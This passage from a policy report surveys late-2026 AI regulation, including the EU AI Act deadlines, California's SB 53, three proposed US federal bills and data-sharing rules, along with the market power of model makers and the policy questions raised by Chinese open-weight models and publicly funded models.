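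These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the Commission's powers over model makers began in August 2026. It can demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its third-quarter revenue were sustained for a year.

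### California and three federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Makers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Makers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and they can't punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, but the law gives it no power to stop a release.

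The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. A June executive order let security agencies see the most cyber-capable models early but gave them no authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not published it as of CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor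 model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Three proposals in Congress would give the government legal power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
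| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could block | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model without prior approval | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous |
| What else stands out | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

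SAFE AI, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three, and its limits on growth could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the length of task that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow nearly tenfold in that time.

Under FRONTIER's original July text, as described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order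 would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

Such an order would require a catastrophic risk, which the July text defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that missed patients' allergies in separate incidents would not qualify, even if it harmed thousands of people. Trahan has since revised the bill, adding a category of risk from AI that improves itself. SAFE AI's liability rule looks more useful for scattered harms, since it wouldn't require a catastrophe. But courts would have to decide whether bad advice that a doctor followed counts as an action by the model.

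Congress has also become less willing to override the states. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. None of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's 2026 announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

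California may impose new requirements on AI companies. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to start working on the recommendations in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). A newer bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

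### Orders to share data

In August 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its results. Google does not have to share its advertising data. Both sides appealed in early 2026, and Google asked to postpone the sharing until the appeal was over. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing might gain little from such an order, though a small newcomer could gain more.

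The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, already requires Google to share search data with rivals on fair terms, after anonymising personal data. Google did this by including only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained in 2024 that this removed about 99% of distinct queries. At Cliqz, extra data helped most with rare queries, so Google could comply while withholding much of the most useful data. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must anonymise the data and whether AI chatbot makers can have it.

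The EU's Data Act covers data from connected products, and most of it has applied since September 2025. A factory can get its machines' vibration readings from the manufacturer and pass them to another company, which may use them to predict breakdowns but not to build a competing machine. The Act doesn't require the factory to share its readings with anyone. It also makes it easier to move between cloud providers, which from January 2027 may no longer charge customers for switching.

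Hospital archives come under a different law, the European Health Data Space. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders of health data in the EU will have to make most kinds of that data available for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. Researchers and companies will apply to a public body for access and work in a secure environment from which they can't take identifiable records. Patients will be able to opt out. The law would reduce data holders' power to refuse access, and it might let someone other than the record-software company assemble a very large pool of data on patient outcomes.

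American law deals more with access to individual records. Since 2021, federal rules have barred makers of certified record software from unreasonably blocking the exchange of patients' information, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The rules limit a company's ability to keep outside assistants away from a hospital's records, though a company can still argue that an exception for privacy, security or technical feasibility applies. Epic opposed the rules while the government was writing them. In January 2020 its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospital leaders to sign a protest letter citing patients' privacy, and about 60 health systems signed.

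Epic's argument was partly right, because records that leave a hospital can end up with app companies that medical privacy law doesn't cover. But a privacy rule that stops data from moving also protects whoever already has it. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. That market became 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google. Much of the change had faded by the end of 2018.

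Large platforms can also get permission from their users in ways that newcomers can't. Radsch describes how technology companies rewrote their terms of service to allow AI training, often without telling users directly. Meta gave Europeans a way to opt out only after a backlash and lawsuits under EU privacy law. Google trains its models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing the same would violate YouTube's terms. Radsch argues that competition authorities miss this kind of power because they examine one market at a time, while Google can use data from search and video to improve AI products in many other markets. The Digital Markets Act partly addresses this by forbidding the largest platforms to combine personal data across their main services without consent.

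Some uses of data don't require moving it. A regulator could ask hospitals to audit AI assistants on their own records and share only the results, as in the test of Epic's updated sepsis model. This would avoid creating another giant database.

### A few makers, closely watched

A market with few model makers is much easier to supervise for dangerous abilities. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and sending one inspector to each for two weeks a year would take roughly 240 inspectors. Putting six evaluators in each of six AI companies would take 36 people, and any flaw they found in a model might affect thousands of hospitals. However, the evaluators wouldn't see what happened to patients.

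The same few makers have ample money and expertise to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Outside critics may also depend on the company. In November, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said that many safety groups had privately agreed with a public statement against Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it.

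Money doesn't guarantee results. The political fund Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations in the quarter before the 2026 elections, while funds that favour AI safety rules became a major force.

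A government can also misuse its power over a handful of companies. MONITOR would let officials decide whether Anthropic may sell its next model, months after a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. These events are a good reason for the time limits, burden of proof and court review in the July version of FRONTIER.

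### Weights that nobody can recall

A government could order Anthropic to stop selling a model. It could also order Alibaba to stop distributing one and websites to remove the weights, but copies that people had already downloaded would still run. Even if Alibaba learned how the Brussels hospital used its model, the free licence wouldn't let it object to most uses.

Open models limit how long a government or a model maker can keep an ability from becoming widely available. But blocking a model's release would stop other developers from copying it, which could lengthen the delay.

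On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, and says companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

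A ban of this kind targets deployers because Congress has little power over the Chinese makers. The government can therefore enforce it through conditions in federal contracts. But the ban treats every use alike, even though a model on a server with no internet connection, like the one in Brussels, can't send patients' files to China. Such a model could still have unwanted behaviour from its training, as any model could. Without good American or European replacements, a broad ban would also push buyers toward the few makers of closed models, giving them more control.

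China might itself restrict the supply. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not selling access through a website or programming interface. The Brussels hospital could keep the model it has, but it can't be sure of getting the next one. If Chinese companies kept more of their models closed, foreign customers would have to rent them, and the makers could see the customers' questions and cut off their access.

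### Utility rules, shared data and public models

Some lawyers would regulate AI more like electricity or railways. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for rules such as a duty to serve customers on equal terms and limits on owning several stages of the supply chain. Competition authorities also worry about such ownership. A duty to serve might have prevented Anthropic from abruptly cutting off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. It could also protect a hospital that has built its work around one model.

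Utility rules suit a stable monopoly, and the market for frontier models is neither stable nor a monopoly. Price control would be especially awkward. Regulators traditionally let a utility recover its running costs and earn a set return on its capital. If the permitted return is 10% and raising money costs 7%, each extra $1 billion of data centres adds $30 million a year to the company's profit, whether or not customers need them. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such rules encourage utilities to overinvest. Applied to an AI lab, they would create a new reason to buy chips, which would work against any government trying to slow AI development. A duty to serve everyone would also need exceptions for models that Google or Anthropic withholds because they could help attackers. Requiring a minimum notice period before a maker withdraws a model would be simpler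 and would still help hospitals that rely on it.

Supporters of compulsory data sharing want newcomers to compete on the quality of their products, without needing years of records. But sharing can shift power toward model makers, because a hospital loses bargaining power once a maker can get equally good records elsewhere. The European Health Data Space could have this effect if the strongest AI labs are best at using what hospitals must share. The Data Act tries to avoid a similar problem by barring the largest platforms from receiving data under its sharing rules. However, the first six companies the EU listed as such platforms, in 2023, included Google and Microsoft but no independent AI lab.

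A publicly funded model would give hospitals an alternative that no company could withdraw. The Swiss public consortium that published its model's training data has shown that such a model can be built, and SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California. The main objection is that a public project could hardly match what the leading labs spend, so its model would probably stay well behind the best private ones.

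A public model could still be good enough for drafting letters and summarising ordinary records. Commercial open-weight models can already do that work, so a public model would have to offer something they don't, such as training data that anyone can inspect and a promise of long-term support. A hospital might accept a somewhat weaker model in return. It would also want to know who sets the limits on the model's answers, because a public model gives that power to a government or a government-funded body.
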